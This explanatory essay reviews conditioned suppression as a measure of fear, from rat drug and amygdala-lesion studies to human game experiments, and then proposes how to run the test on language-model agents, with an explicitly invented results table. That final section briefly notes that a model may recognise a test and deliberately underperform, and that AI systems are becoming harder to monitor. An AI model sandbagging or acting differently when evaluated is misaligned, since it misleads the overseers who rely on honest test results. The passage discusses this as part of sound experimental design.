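Millenson and Leslie thought the results were more consistent than they seemed. When they separated single doses from repeated treatment, they found that single doses of the minor tranquilizers, which include benzodiazepines and barbiturates, relieved suppression fairly consistently. Reserpine and the phenothiazines, a group of antipsychotic drugs, did so fairly consistently only in studies that gave them repeatedly. This modestly supports the idea that suppression measures fear, because doctors were already using minor tranquilizers to treat anxiety.

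### When the ratio improves for the wrong reason

Blackman uses unpublished data from D. Sanger to illustrate another problem. A rat earned food for every tenth press and was given chlordiazepoxide, a benzodiazepine, at different doses. As the dose increased from 2 to 16 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the suppression ratio rose steadily toward the value for no suppression. This looks like a clear case of a drug relieving fear.

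The response rates make the drug's effect on fear much less clear. At the lower doses the rat pressed more both during the signal and without it. Between 8 and 16 milligrams, the rat's pressing during the signal hardly changed, and the ratio improved almost entirely because the rat pressed less when the signal was off. The larger dose may simply have made the rat drowsy.

An increase in pressing during the signal may have little to do with fear. Some rats stop pressing only as the shock approaches, and Millenson and Leslie pointed out that a drug could change the amount of suppression by disturbing the rat's sense of timing. Experimenters can reduce the problem by varying the length of the signal, so that the rat cannot tell when the shock is due. Millenson and Hendry found in 1967 that this produced consistent suppression throughout the signal.

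### Relief from a shock signal but not from a food signal

Miczek's 1973 experiment avoids most of these problems. He gave chlordiazepoxide to rats that were pressing for food on a schedule with unpredictable rewards. For some rats a signal ended with a shock, and for others it ended with free food. Both signals suppressed pressing in much the same way. The drug reduced the suppression before shock, more so at higher doses, without greatly changing baseline pressing, but it did not reduce the suppression before food.

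Chlordiazepoxide increased pressing only in the rats that were expecting a shock, which is among the best evidence that fear is involved in conditioned suppression. If the drug had worked by disturbing the rats' timing, making them restless, or raising any low rate of pressing, it should also have increased pressing during the signal that did not predict shock. The argument isn't circular, because the drug's reputation for reducing anxiety came from its use in patients and not from experiments on lever pressing.

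The drug might have produced this difference by making the rats hungrier, but hungrier rats usually press faster between signals too, and Miczek's rats showed no large increase. Hunger would have given the rats expecting a shock more reason to keep pressing. The rats expecting free food would have wanted both that food and the food from the lever more, and the two effects might have canceled out. It is harder to rule out that the drug made the shock itself less unpleasant, and the signal less frightening only for that reason.

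### Suppression without freezing

Most research on the brain and learned fear has concentrated on the amygdala, a cluster of small regions, called nuclei, deep in each side of the brain. *Emotion Circuits in the Brain* (LeDoux, 2000) describes how information about a tone reaches the lateral nucleus, which connects directly and indirectly with the central nucleus. The central nucleus connects with regions that control freezing, heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormones. Kellicutt and Schwartzbaum (1963) found that large lesions of the amygdala interfered with conditioned suppression, as one would expect if suppression depends on fear.

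The fear pathway divides after the amygdala, and lesions there can target regions such as the periaqueductal gray, a part of the midbrain involved in freezing. Amorapanth, Nader and LeDoux (1999), in *Lesions of Periaqueductal Gray Dissociate-Conditioned Freezing From Conditioned Suppression Behavior in Rats*, trained rats to press a bar for food and then paired a tone with shock four times over two days. They destroyed the periaqueductal gray in some rats and gave others a sham operation, the same surgery without the damage. The rats with lesions no longer froze during the tone, but the tone still suppressed their bar pressing as much as before.

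The lesion result shows that freezing is not necessary for suppression, even though Bouton and Bolles had found that intact rats that froze more also pressed less. It rules out the simplest version of the competing-response theory, in which the rat stops pressing only because it is frozen in place. It does not rule out every version, because a rat that cannot freeze might turn away from the bar or run.

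The lesion might instead have made the rats less afraid. If a rat must be more afraid to freeze than to stop pressing, this could have reduced freezing without changing suppression, which may have already been nearly complete, as it was for Annau's rats over a wide range of shocks. This explanation is less likely if the periaqueductal gray only carries out a decision made elsewhere in the brain. But Wright and McDannald note that some studies suggest it does more than trigger freezing. If it also helps the animal judge how dangerous a signal is, damaging it could reduce fear as well as the ability to freeze.

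### A disagreement about the amygdala

In 1997 Killcross, Robbins and Everitt reported that two parts of the amygdala have different functions. Their rats could press either of two levers. One lever sometimes turned on a signal that ended with a shock, and the other sometimes turned on a harmless signal. Rats with damage to the central nucleus showed less suppression during the shock signal but still learned to avoid the lever that produced it. Rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a group of nuclei that includes the lateral nucleus, showed normal suppression during the signal but did not learn to avoid the lever.

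Each lesion spared the ability that the other impaired, so difficulty alone cannot explain both results. If only avoidance had suffered, the reason might have been that avoiding a particular lever is harder than stopping at a signal.

The finding conflicted with LeDoux's account, which predicts that damage to the lateral nucleus weakens suppression. His laboratory objected that the lesions had not targeted the upper part of the nucleus, which it considers the most important for learning about threats. *Modulation of instrumental responding by a conditioned threat stimulus*, a later paper from the same laboratory, adds that the conflicting studies had used very different amounts of training, and that some had used complicated tasks in which suppression was only one component. Training did matter in the 1997 experiment, where both lesions reduced suppression at first but the rats with basolateral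 damage later caught up.

Lee, Dickinson and Everitt (2005), in *Conditioned suppression and freezing as measures of aversive Pavlovian conditioning*, tested the effect of training directly. They measured freezing and suppression in the same rats, and measured suppression both when the rats had met the signal and shock while working for food ("on-baseline") and when they had met them separately from that work ("off-baseline"). After nine pairings of signal and shock, damage to either the basolateral amygdala or the central nucleus abolished every sign of learned fear. After 33 pairings, some of the signs returned:

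| Damage | Freezing | On-baseline suppression | Off-baseline suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basolateral amygdala | Partial recovery | Full recovery | Full recovery |
| Central nucleus | Partial recovery | Full recovery | No full recovery |
| Both | None | None | None |

Lee and colleagues concluded that learned fear initially depends on the two regions working in sequence, but that after long training an animal can use parallel routes through the amygdala. This largely reconciles the two laboratories' findings, since a lesion may abolish suppression in a rat that has had only a few shocks but spare it in a heavily trained one. In 2011, McDannald and Galarce found that conclusions about what the basolateral amygdala does also depend on whether fear is measured by freezing or by suppression.

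The rats with central damage recovered suppression fully only when they had received the shocks while working for food. They may have learned that pressing the lever was dangerous, because some of those shocks followed a press. Killcross and his colleagues had found that rats with this damage could still learn to avoid a lever that led to shock. If so, two rats could have the same suppression ratio, one because it feared the signal and the other because of what it had learned about the lever. This is less likely when suppression is tested with a signal that the animal learned about elsewhere.

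*Modulation of instrumental responding by a conditioned threat stimulus* followed that approach, with only three pairings of tone and shock in a separate chamber. The experimenters then made the lesions and tested whether the tone stopped the rats from licking a spout for sugar water. Damage to either the lateral or the central nucleus on both sides weakened the suppression.

To test whether the lateral and central nuclei of the amygdala had to work together, the experimenters damaged the lateral nucleus on one side of the brain and the central nucleus on the other, so neither side had both nuclei intact. In a comparison group, they damaged both nuclei on the same side and left the other side intact. Both groups lost one lateral and one central nucleus, but the tone suppressed licking less in the rats with damage on opposite sides. This suggests that suppression depends on a connection between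 the nuclei.

Freezing, by contrast, fell by similar amounts in both groups after surgery, although only one group had lost the connection on both sides. The groups had only eight and seven rats, so a modest difference in freezing may have gone undetected. Still, the result is another sign that suppression is not just a by-product of freezing.

### Damage outside the amygdala

The posterior paraventricular nucleus, a small region of the thalamus, connects with the central amygdala. Li, Dong and colleagues (2014), in *Lesions of the posterior paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus attenuate fear expression*, trained rats to press a bar for sugar pellets and paired a tone with shock ten times. They made the lesions the next day and tested the rats after a week's recovery. Over the first three tones of the test, the 13 rats with damage confined to this nucleus froze less and pressed the bar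 more than the 17 control rats did. Seven rats with larger lesions showed similar effects.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the rats were pressing more simply because they wanted the pellets more. Each pellet required more presses than the last (1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and so on, up to 219), and the researchers noted where each rat gave up. The lesions did not change this point, whether or not the rats were short of food. The rats also moved around normally before the first tone. Since a single small lesion weakened both freezing and suppression without a detectable effect on appetite or movement, the two measures probably share some cause.

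The lesion's effect on that common cause is less clear. The lesioned rats learned to fear a new tone as quickly as the controls and froze to it just as much, so they could still be afraid and freeze. Li and colleagues describe the effect as a loss of fear expression, but such a loss should also have reduced freezing to the new tone. The lesion may have made it harder to retrieve a memory formed before the surgery. Alternatively, the new training, which used a stronger shock, may have produced enough fear to hide the effect.

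*Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex Regulates Instrumental Conditioned Punishment, but not Pavlovian Conditioned Fear* reports a different effect from lesions of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that earlier work had linked with the ability to infer the results of an action. In a two-lever task like that of Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues, rats with the lesion did not learn to avoid the punished lever, but they suppressed their pressing normally while the shock signal was on.

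In a second experiment, the rats learned before surgery which lever was dangerous. After surgery, the rats with lesions stopped avoiding that lever sooner than the controls did when neither lever produced shocks, but they could relearn the difference once the shocks returned. Suppression during the signal was again normal. Both experiments count against the idea that conditioned suppression is accidental punishment, because if it were, rats that learned poorly from punishment should have shown less suppression.

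### One fear state or several learning systems

LeDoux attributes fear to a system with many outputs. By "fear system" he means circuits that detect and respond to danger, whether or not the animal consciously feels anything. In 2015 his laboratory preferred to call the training "threat conditioning", because "fear conditioning" implies that the animal acquires a subjective state.

If a single system produces every sign of fear, damage near its start should weaken them all, while damage to one output should remove only one. Many results fit this prediction. Combined damage to the basolateral and central amygdala abolished both freezing and suppression, even after 33 pairings. Damage to the periaqueductal gray abolished only freezing, and other experiments had found that damage to part of the hypothalamus reduced the blood pressure response but spared freezing. The central amygdala is also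 necessary for a shock signal to speed up avoidance, so it must do more than make the animal stop moving.

The main alternative is that several systems learn about danger separately, and that "fear" is a loose name for what they do. The results of Killcross and his colleagues seem to support this view strongly, but their two measures may not both have measured fear. A rat may avoid a lever because it knows what the lever does, just as a driver can avoid a road with a speed camera without being afraid of the camera. The lesions may therefore have separated fear of a signal from knowledge about an action, rather than two kinds of fear.

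The results of Lee and colleagues are harder to explain with the one-state view. After long training, rats with either kind of damage partly recovered their freezing, but only those with basolateral damage fully recovered off-baseline suppression. A single level of fear, with a lower threshold for suppression than for freezing, does not easily produce that pattern. Shumake and Monfils found a similar mismatch in intact rats: their treatment for fear memories reduced freezing but not suppression.

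Freezing and suppression most plausibly share a source in the amygdala but can also change separately. The thalamic lesion and the combined amygdala lesion each changed more than one response, which is enough by Skinner's standard to justify talking about a state. But it doesn't justify treating the suppression ratio as a measure of how much fear an animal has. A drug or lesion that reduces both suppression and freezing, without changing appetite or movement, has probably acted on something they share. One that reduces suppression alone may have left the rest of the animal's fear intact.

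## Human studies, where people can also say what they feel

Human experiments seem to offer the most direct check on the suppression ratio because people, unlike rats, can say whether they were afraid during the warning signal. An experimenter could measure how much each volunteer slows down during the signal and then ask how frightened they were. If suppression measures fear, those who slow down most should usually report the most fear. This check has been hard to make, partly because people often keep working during the signal.

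### Volunteers who kept working

Researchers have studied conditioned suppression in humans since at least 1958, when Frederick Kanfer measured how fast people talked during a warning signal. In 1974 Di Giusto, Di Giusto and King recorded people's heart rate and muscle tension during conditioned suppression.

A University of Houston thesis, *The effects of a pre-aversive stimulus upon the operant behavior*, reports how many people reacted in each way. Twenty male students spent two hours pressing buttons to check three voltmeters for needle movements, which came every two minutes on average. Ten earned a dime for each movement they caught, and the other ten got a shock to the leg for each one they missed. Starting half an hour into the session, a clicker sounded ten times for a minute each, and each minute ended with an unavoidable shock.

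The ten men working for dimes were in much the same position as the rats in the 1941 experiment, but only one of them pressed significantly less during the clicker. Four pressed more, and five showed no reliable change. The results were the same for the ten men working to avoid shock. Yet heart rate rose significantly during the clicker in nine of the men working for dimes and seven of those working to avoid shock.

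Rats suppress less when stopping has worse consequences, but the consequences made no visible difference here. A needle movement lasted 30 seconds in the dime group and 5 seconds in the other. A man who stopped pressing for the whole minute would have missed a dime about a quarter of the time in the dime group, and received an extra shock nearly half the time in the other. The thesis attributes the faster pressing in both groups to the men's lives outside the laboratory, where acting on a warning had often helped.

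Xia, Gurkina and Bach (2019), in *Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer after human threat conditioning*, had people work for chocolate by repeatedly pressing the space bar to steer a coin across a screen. On some trials they had to get the coin into a vending machine to win a chocolate. On others they had to keep it out, because if it went in, the machine would drop a soda can on a chocolate they already had. They then stopped playing and watched the screen change color. One color ended with an electric shock half the time, and the other never did. Finally they played again, without shocks, on backgrounds of the two colors.

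Compared with the other color, the shock color made the 35 volunteers in the second experiment sweat more, widened their pupils and slowed their hearts. Heart rate had gone up in the Houston thesis, so a researcher cannot assume that a frightened person's heart will speed up. The shock color did not noticeably slow the volunteers' pressing for chocolate, nor had it in the first experiment, with 21 people. It did make them press faster to keep the coin out of the machine, much as a shock signal speeds up rats that are working to avoid shock. The people whose bodies reacted most did not show larger changes in pressing.

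Two features of the design may have hidden some suppression. A player needed about 32 presses in five seconds to land the coin, so anyone who slowed down by a fifth would probably have lost the chocolate. Xia and colleagues also measured bodily responses while shocks were still coming but tested pressing after the shocks had stopped, when some of the fear may have faded. The faster pressing in the second experiment appeared only in the first half of the test.

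*In search of the behavioral effects of fear* (2022) reports a similar failure when volunteers worked for money. The warning signal strongly affected their sweating and startle responses, but the volunteers did not work significantly less during it than during a signal they had never seen before.

Xia and colleagues cite several experiments with shock that did find suppression when experimenters told people what response to make, without first training them to earn a reward with it. They could not explain why their own task gave a different result.

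People may have kept working partly because the shocks were weak. Xia and colleagues set the shock for each volunteer somewhat below a clearly painful level, as experimenters more or less have to when people are free to leave. Annau's rats kept pressing through the signal for the weakest shock, so a rat might not have stopped for these shocks either. Even so, suppression would have failed as a test for fear here. If sweating and startle are signs of fear, these volunteers were afraid, and a count of their key presses would not have shown it.

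### A game in which stopping pays

Arcediano, Ortega and Matute (1996), in *A Behavioral Preparation for the Study of Human Pavlovian Conditioning*, used a video game designed to produce suppression without any aversive event. This avoided the problem of finding something unpleasant enough for people.

The player learns to destroy invading Martians by pressing the space bar. Sometimes the screen flashes white. The player knows from the instructions that the flashing is the Martians' shield and that pressing must stop while it lasts. Arcediano and colleagues describe the penalty for failing to stop as lost points, but Greville, Newton and colleagues (2012), in *Conditioned suppression in a virtual environment*, say that all the Martians land and the player loses the game.

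The warning signals are changes in background color. One color always comes before the shield, and another never does. Nobody tells the players about the colors. Over repeated trials, they begin to press less during the first color, before the shield appears, and keep pressing during the second. Their suppression ratios form a learning curve similar to that of rats.

A player can do this without being afraid, because it is the best way to play. Suppose that a successful press gains g points, that a press during the shield loses L points, and that p is the chance that the shield will be up when the next press lands. Pressing is worthwhile only if

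(1 − p)g > pL, or p < g/(g + L)

If a hit gains 1 point and a mistake loses 49, the player should stop as soon as the chance of meeting the shield passes 1 in 50. During the dangerous color that chance soon becomes much higher, and during the safe color it is zero. Even a perfectly calm player who has noticed the colors will therefore have a low suppression ratio for the dangerous color and a ratio of about 0.5 for the safe one.

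In the Martians game, stopping prevents the loss, which makes it closer to avoidance than to conditioned suppression in the original sense. Estes and Skinner's rats had no such reason to stop, because the shock came whatever they did. Xia and colleagues also object that the game rewards players for stopping, so the players may be pursuing a goal, through a different psychological mechanism from the one in animals.

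The objection matters less for Arcediano and colleagues, who wanted to know whether people had learned that one event predicts another. In their second experiment, they also asked players afterward to judge the two colors. They hoped to connect research on conditioning in animals with research on how people judge causes. Other researchers have used human suppression tasks to study similar questions. *The resistance of renewal to instructions* (2007), for example, describes four experiments on whether suppression that has faded in one setting returns in the setting where people first learned it, and whether instructions about the settings can change that.

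Some players may well have been tense about losing, but the game would produce the same scores without any tension. Much of the animal evidence on prediction, such as the learning curves and the different responses to dangerous and safe signals, therefore has a human counterpart that doesn't require fear.

### Shooting crates in a virtual building

Greville and colleagues wanted a game that included something actually unpleasant but didn't penalize players for continuing to play. Players walked through virtual rooms and shot at wooden crates, which took four hits to break and sometimes contained gold worth points. They then walked through twelve rooms without crates while the lights occasionally turned red or green for five seconds. A two-second burst of white noise followed one of the colors four times out of five and never followed the other. Each player had chosen how loud the noise would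 be, and their choices ranged from 65 to 75 decibels. Afterward the players went back to shooting crates, and each color came on five more times without the noise. Greville and colleagues analyzed the results of 29 people.

| Average per player | Color that had preceded noise | Safe color |
|---|---|---|
| Shots fired | 37.0 | 37.3 |
| Shots that hit a crate | 23.4 | 27.5 |
| Crates destroyed | 5.9 | 6.6 |
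| Accuracy | 66% | 74% |

The players fired as often as ever but missed more, and the drop in accuracy was statistically significant. The drop in hits was only marginally significant when Greville and colleagues compared the two colors directly, but hits fell significantly below each player's own rate just before the light changed. Counting only trigger pulls, this game's closest equivalent to Estes and Skinner's lever presses, would not have revealed any effect.

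Anxiety may have made the players less accurate. Greville and colleagues compare their result with a small study of seven police officers, who shot less accurately at an opponent who fired back than at one who did not. But at least two players said they had shot at the colored light to try to stop the noise. Those shots counted as misses, and the software did not record where the misses went. Two players could not have produced the whole effect, because the group lost about 120 hits and two average players who fired every shot at the light would have lost about 55. If a few more did the same without mentioning it, this strategy could explain most of the result.

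Nobody had told these players that they couldn't control the noise, but Xia and colleagues told their volunteers that key presses were unrelated to the shocks. People's beliefs about the procedure can matter as much as the procedure itself, and such beliefs are much harder to influence or find out in rats.

After the game, the players rated the noise 3.93 out of 5 for unpleasantness. They rated their expectation of it at an average of 4.28 after the dangerous color and 1.69 after the safe one. For the group as a whole, both expectation and accuracy differed between the colors. Across individuals, however, neither the expectation ratings nor the unpleasantness ratings correlated with any measure of shooting, although with 29 people only a correlation stronger than about 0.37 would have been significant.

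Greville and colleagues conclude that suppression may not always reflect the anxiety a person experiences, and that people may sometimes feel anxious without showing suppression. This is plausible, but their ratings don't test it directly. They asked whether the noise was unpleasant and whether people saw it coming. A person can say yes to both without having been afraid, as when they know a neighbor is about to start drilling and hate the sound.

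### A scream instead of a noise

A few years later, in *Frozen with fear*, Allcoat, Greville and colleagues (2015) from the same laboratory replaced the noise with a stronger event, a woman's scream at 90 decibels. They also varied the length of the light between two and four seconds, so that players could not tell exactly when the scream was due, and added a new third color at the test.

This time the 39 players did fire less. The mean suppression ratio for shots was 0.450 during the color that had preceded the scream, 0.525 during the safe color and 0.491 during the new one. Hits followed the same pattern. The ratios differed significantly between the dangerous and safe colors. Because no scream came during the test and players gained nothing by holding fire, this is better evidence of an emotional effect than anything in the Martians game.

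The effect is small, however. A ratio of 0.450 means that shooting fell by about 18%, while Annau's rats on the stronger shocks stopped responding almost completely. The dangerous color came on only twice in the test, for about six seconds altogether, so at the rate Greville's players fired, each person would have lost fewer than two shots. Nearly half of the gap between the dangerous and safe colors came from people shooting slightly more during the safe color than during the new one. Rescorla had pointed out this problem with safe signals in animal experiments.

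Allcoat and colleagues describe the slower shooting as "freezing-like", but they recorded players' joypad responses, not whether their bodies went still, and they do not report any ratings of fear. They suggest that later studies could test whether generally anxious people show more suppression. Xia and colleagues gave their volunteers a standard anxiety questionnaire to check that the group was typical, but did not report whether the more anxious people pressed differently.

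Studying people is useful because researchers can compare how much a person slows down during the signal with how afraid that person feels at the time, but these experiments mostly lack that comparison. The nearest substitutes are bodily reactions, which did not track pressing in Xia's volunteers, and expectations, which did not track shooting in Greville's volunteers.

The missing ratings would have to be collected carefully, because asking players what they feel during the signal would interrupt the game and lower the shot count even if they felt no fear. Answers given afterward would depend on memory and on what players had by then worked out about the purpose of the experiment. One way around this is to use the same people and the same signal, but ask about fear on some trials and count shots on others. The experimenter could then check whether people who report more fear also shoot less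 during the signal.

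## Designing the test for a language model

If an experimenter asks a language model whether it is afraid, its answer is weaker evidence than a person's, because the model learned to write from human text that includes descriptions of fear and of what frightened people say. The experimenter could instead count how much work the model completes during a warning signal, a measure that doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full conditioned suppression procedure on an AI system, so an experimenter would first have to choose replacements for the lever, the tone and the shock.

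### Context, weights and tools

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a large share of the text people have published, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and only the context changes. The context is all the text the model takes as input, including instructions and both sides of the conversation so far.

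Many language models now work as agents. Software gives the model tools, such as a code interpreter or web search, adds the result of each action to the model's context, and prompts it to act again. An agent can work on one task for hours, so an experimenter has ongoing behavior to interrupt.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that, unless somebody intervenes inside a language model, each reply depends on the weights, the context and a random choice among likely continuations. An earlier event can therefore affect the model's behavior only if it has changed the weights or is still in the context. Starting a new conversation with nothing carried over distinguishes the two, because only a change stored in the weights, called a lasting state, will persist. A change that disappears was an in-context state. Schulz and Scheuber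 use "state" for any change in how a machine responds, whether or not it resembles a mental state.

### Replacing the lever, the tone and the shock

| Part of the procedure | Rat | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline behavior | Lever presses per minute | Problems solved or tool calls made per block of work |
| Warning signal | Tone or light | Neutral marker in the context |
| Aversive event | Electric shock | Unknown |
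| Measure | A/(A+B) | A/(A+B), from blocks with and without the marker |

A hungry rat presses a lever without prompting, so it has a natural rate of pressing. A model does nothing until software sends it an input, and then it produces text at a speed that depends largely on the hardware. Its actions per minute would partly measure how busy the computers were. A better measure is the amount of work per block, with each block ending after a fixed amount of generated text.

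The agent also needs something to do besides work, or it cannot easily work less. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let three Claude models move between four rooms, read letters, return to a hallway, or wait and reason, in sessions of 10 or 20 minutes. The study was about preferences, but an experimenter could add a marker to such an environment and see whether the agent reads fewer letters while the marker is present.

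A model has no body and cannot freeze, but that alone does not rule out the test, because rats that could no longer freeze after brain lesions still stopped pressing. A model could solve fewer problems for many reasons. It might refuse some, check its answers repeatedly, investigate the marker or make more mistakes. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that agents can reach the same outcome by very different routes, so researchers should study the sequence of actions as well as the final score. For this test, that means recording how many problems the model attempts as well as how many it solves. If two agents each solve 24 problems, one that attempted 25 has slowed down, while one that attempted 41 has kept working but become less accurate.

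Replacing the shock is much harder. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines the outcome in human conditioning as a biologically relevant event that changes behavior without any learning. Shock fits this definition, but a language model has no biology and learned most of its responses from text and later training. A failed tool call, a harsh message or the loss of finished work might be aversive to the model, or might be no different to it from any other text.

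Engineers can avoid this problem by building the reaction into the agent. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes an agent designed so that learned cues bias its actions. Finding that a cue affects such an agent would reveal little, because its designers built it to respond to cues.

Annau ran a better check by testing whether rats would press less when pressing itself produced a weak shock. An experimenter could likewise send a harsh message whenever the agent takes a particular action and see whether the agent avoids that action. In one condition of Tagliabue and Dung's study, a model earned 20 coins for entering a room of critical and belittling letters and 2 for entering a room devoted to its favorite topics. A model that gives up coins to stay out of the first room is treating the letters as something to avoid, though it may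 do so because its training rewarded responses that people like.

The aversive event must also not make the work harder. If the marker comes before tools fail, the agent will solve fewer problems simply because its tools don't work. The event should therefore come after the marked block, and the final test should use the marker without the event.

Unlike a tone played to an untrained rat, almost any text can already mean something to a language model. A model trained to follow instructions may take a repeated marker as a request to stop, slow down or change its approach. One precaution is to always show a status line containing one of several arbitrary words, and to vary which word serves as the marker across copies of the model.

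A model may also recognize the experiment as a test or deliberately underperform, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The model's beliefs about the purpose of the test may matter most. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were being evaluated did not significantly change their performance, but telling them what the evaluation measured did, in opposite directions depending on whether the information was correct. An experimenter should therefore avoid hinting that the marker is supposed to be frightening.

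### An invented experiment with four markers

Suppose an agent works through a long list of short programming problems and usually solves about 40 per block. The experimenter makes 400 identical copies and gives 100 copies each of four histories. These histories take place in an unrelated task, just as Rescorla's rats learned about the tone away from the lever:

- For the first group, the marker always comes before an event that the agent has been shown to avoid.
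- The second group gets the same number of markers and events, but at unrelated times.
- For the third group, the marker comes before an event that the agent will work to obtain.
- For the fourth group, nothing follows the marker, but it comes with a long, irrelevant passage of text.

All the copies then return to the programming problems, where the marker appears without any event. The following results are invented:

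| Marker | Solved in the block before (B) | Solved during the marker (A) | Ratio A/(A+B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired with the bad event | 40 | 24 | 0.38 |
| Unpaired | 36 | 35 | 0.49 |
| Paired with a good event | 40 | 39 | 0.49 |
| Distracting | 40 | 34 | 0.46 |

This pattern would support a fear-like interpretation. The marker reduced work by 40% in the first group but hardly at all in the second, so the bad events alone cannot explain the drop. The two counts also show something the ratio would hide, which is that the second group solved slightly fewer problems even without the marker. Unpredictable bad events might have disturbed its work in general.

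The third group matters because rats also stop pressing during a signal for free food. If the good marker had also produced a ratio of 0.38, the agent might have been reacting to any important event it expected. The comparison is fair only if the good event is about as important to the agent as the bad one. The experimenter could check this beforehand by measuring how much work the agent will do to obtain the good event and to prevent the bad one.

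The fourth group shows how much less work the agent does when it has irrelevant text to process. If distraction had also reduced work by 40%, the timing could still help separate the two explanations. Distraction should be strongest when the marker is new, whereas the tone in the 1941 experiment had no such effect at first and developed one over several hours of pairings.

These comparisons cannot rule out that the first group learned that the marker means "slow down". It would help to add a second task in which solving problems prevents the bad event. Warning signals slow rats that are working for food but often speed up rats that are working to avoid shock. An agent that has learned to slow down at the marker should do so on both tasks. A calm agent that plans sensibly might speed up on the second task, but it would have no reason to slow down on the first, where slowing down doesn't prevent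 the bad event. Neither explanation would easily account for an agent that slows down on the first task and speeds up on the second.

Identical copies are a great advantage in such an experiment because they differ only in their histories and in the random choices they make as they work, whereas Rescorla had to use different rats in each group. Schulz and Scheuber treat an identical copy without the history as the basic control for any claim about a machine's state. They add that comparison with this copy shows only that the history mattered, not which part of it did. To identify the part that mattered, the experimenter needs a copy with nearly the same history, such as the second group's.

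Schulz's *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) shows that such a close comparison is possible. The two copies in each pair received the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs.

### Experience, description and direct intervention

Schulz and Scheuber distinguish three ways of producing a state in a machine. A state comes from description when the input names or portrays it, as a story about a terrified soldier does. It comes from consequences when it results from the outcomes of the machine's own actions and nothing in the input names it. It comes from perturbation when an experimenter directly changes the model's weights or internal activity, as in steering experiments. Conditioned suppression fits the second category loosely, because the aversive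 event occurs whatever the model does. But it shares that category's main advantage, since neither the marker nor the event has to mention fear.

Schulz and Scheuber use a 2004 experiment by Olsson and Phelps to show why this matters. People learned to fear a face in one of three ways. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive the shock, and some only heard from the experimenters that a shock would follow. All three groups later reacted to the face with a similar change in skin conductance. When Olsson and Phelps showed the face too briefly for anyone to see it consciously, the people who had received or watched the shocks still reacted, but those who had only heard about them did not. *Social modulation of decision-making*, a review of research on people and other animals, describes the same result.

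The three kinds of learning looked alike on one measure, but a second measure showed that one kind differed from the other two. Similarly, two models could have the same suppression ratio, one because of its history with the marker and the other because someone had told it the marker was bad.

For an in-context state, though, experience and description can be the same thing. If a fresh copy of the model receives an exact transcript of another copy's session, the two have the same weights and the same context, so nothing distinguishes the copy that went through the session from the one that only read about it. This differs from the human case, where reading a perfect record of someone else's shocks is not the same as being shocked.

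The difference is clearer when training changes the weights. One copy could be trained with the marker coming before the bad event. A second could read a record of that training, and a third could be told in one sentence what the marker predicts. These copies would correspond roughly to the people who were shocked, those who watched, and those who were told.

Training the weights with rewards and penalties could, however, cause accidental punishment, an old problem in the rat experiments. Such training makes outputs that score well more likely, so a penalty after the marker might weaken whatever the agent had just been doing, just as a shock that happens to follow a lever press might weaken pressing. Using one task for training and another for the test should reduce the problem.

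### Results that human writing could predict

Unlike a rat, a language model has probably seen many descriptions of conditioned suppression, and many stories in which people can't concentrate because they expect something terrible. It might solve fewer problems during the marker because similar texts usually continue that way. Schulz and Scheuber consider such extrapolation from training text the most important alternative explanation to test.

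One proposed test for in-context states uses forecasts from other language models. The experimenter shows the planned material to at least two models from other developers and tells them what the experiment will measure. Each predicts the result for a person who read the material and for a model that read it, under several wordings. If the predictions match the direction and approximate size of the actual result, the experiment cannot show whether the model has a state or is only continuing the text. The model might still have the state, because a model with a fear-like process could also behave as human writing predicts. If the predictions are wrong and the result holds across repeated runs, researchers have a reason to investigate the model's internals.

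Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a 2025 experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues, in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and then lower after reading relaxation texts. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes for a person reading the same texts. The questionnaire scores are therefore little evidence of anything like anxiety in GPT-4.

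A language model could undermine an experiment on conditioned suppression by forecasting the result from its training text. Textbooks describe the drop in lever pressing, its dependence on pairing the signal with shock, and even blocking, so a model that reproduced all of these might only be reproducing the literature. An experimenter would learn more from a measure that people have not written about, such as how the warning marker changes the kinds of mistakes the model makes in a new programming language.

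A forecast does not work for a lasting state, because another model cannot read a change in the weights the way it reads a story. Schulz and Scheuber instead suggest a "told copy", which is the same model before the training, with the training material or a description of its history in its context. If the told copy slows down at the marker as much as the trained model, the result is not evidence that the training did more than a description can do. If the told copy does not slow down, the experimenter must still check that it can use descriptions of this kind at all.

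Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 published studies that applied psychiatric terms to a machine or produced a comparable state in one. None ran a test that excluded extrapolation from human text. The problem did not arise in nine, either because the machine had never learned from text or because every condition gave it the same input. A description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect in twelve others.

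Two language models coded the studies, and no human checked their coding. They classified 41 of the 43 the same way, which makes careless errors less likely, but both could have made the same mistake. The main finding is fairly easy to check because it depends on whether the studies ran a particular kind of test.

### The nearest published experiments

*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) came closest to pairing a neutral signal with a bad event. In 100 short exercises, a model saw a cue, such as a keyword or the name of a software tool, together with failures or other negative feedback over four turns. After two turns of unrelated conversation, the cue returned, and another language model judged from the tested model's first response whether it had learned to avoid or adapt to the problem.

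The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-R1, succeeded 69.7% of the time, while five doctoral students succeeded every time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current ones. More importantly, Qin and colleagues measured the first choice a model made, not whether a task it was already doing was disrupted. Choosing a reliable tool over one that has repeatedly failed is sensible and doesn't require fear. A rat gains no such advantage when it stops pressing the lever, because the shock comes anyway.

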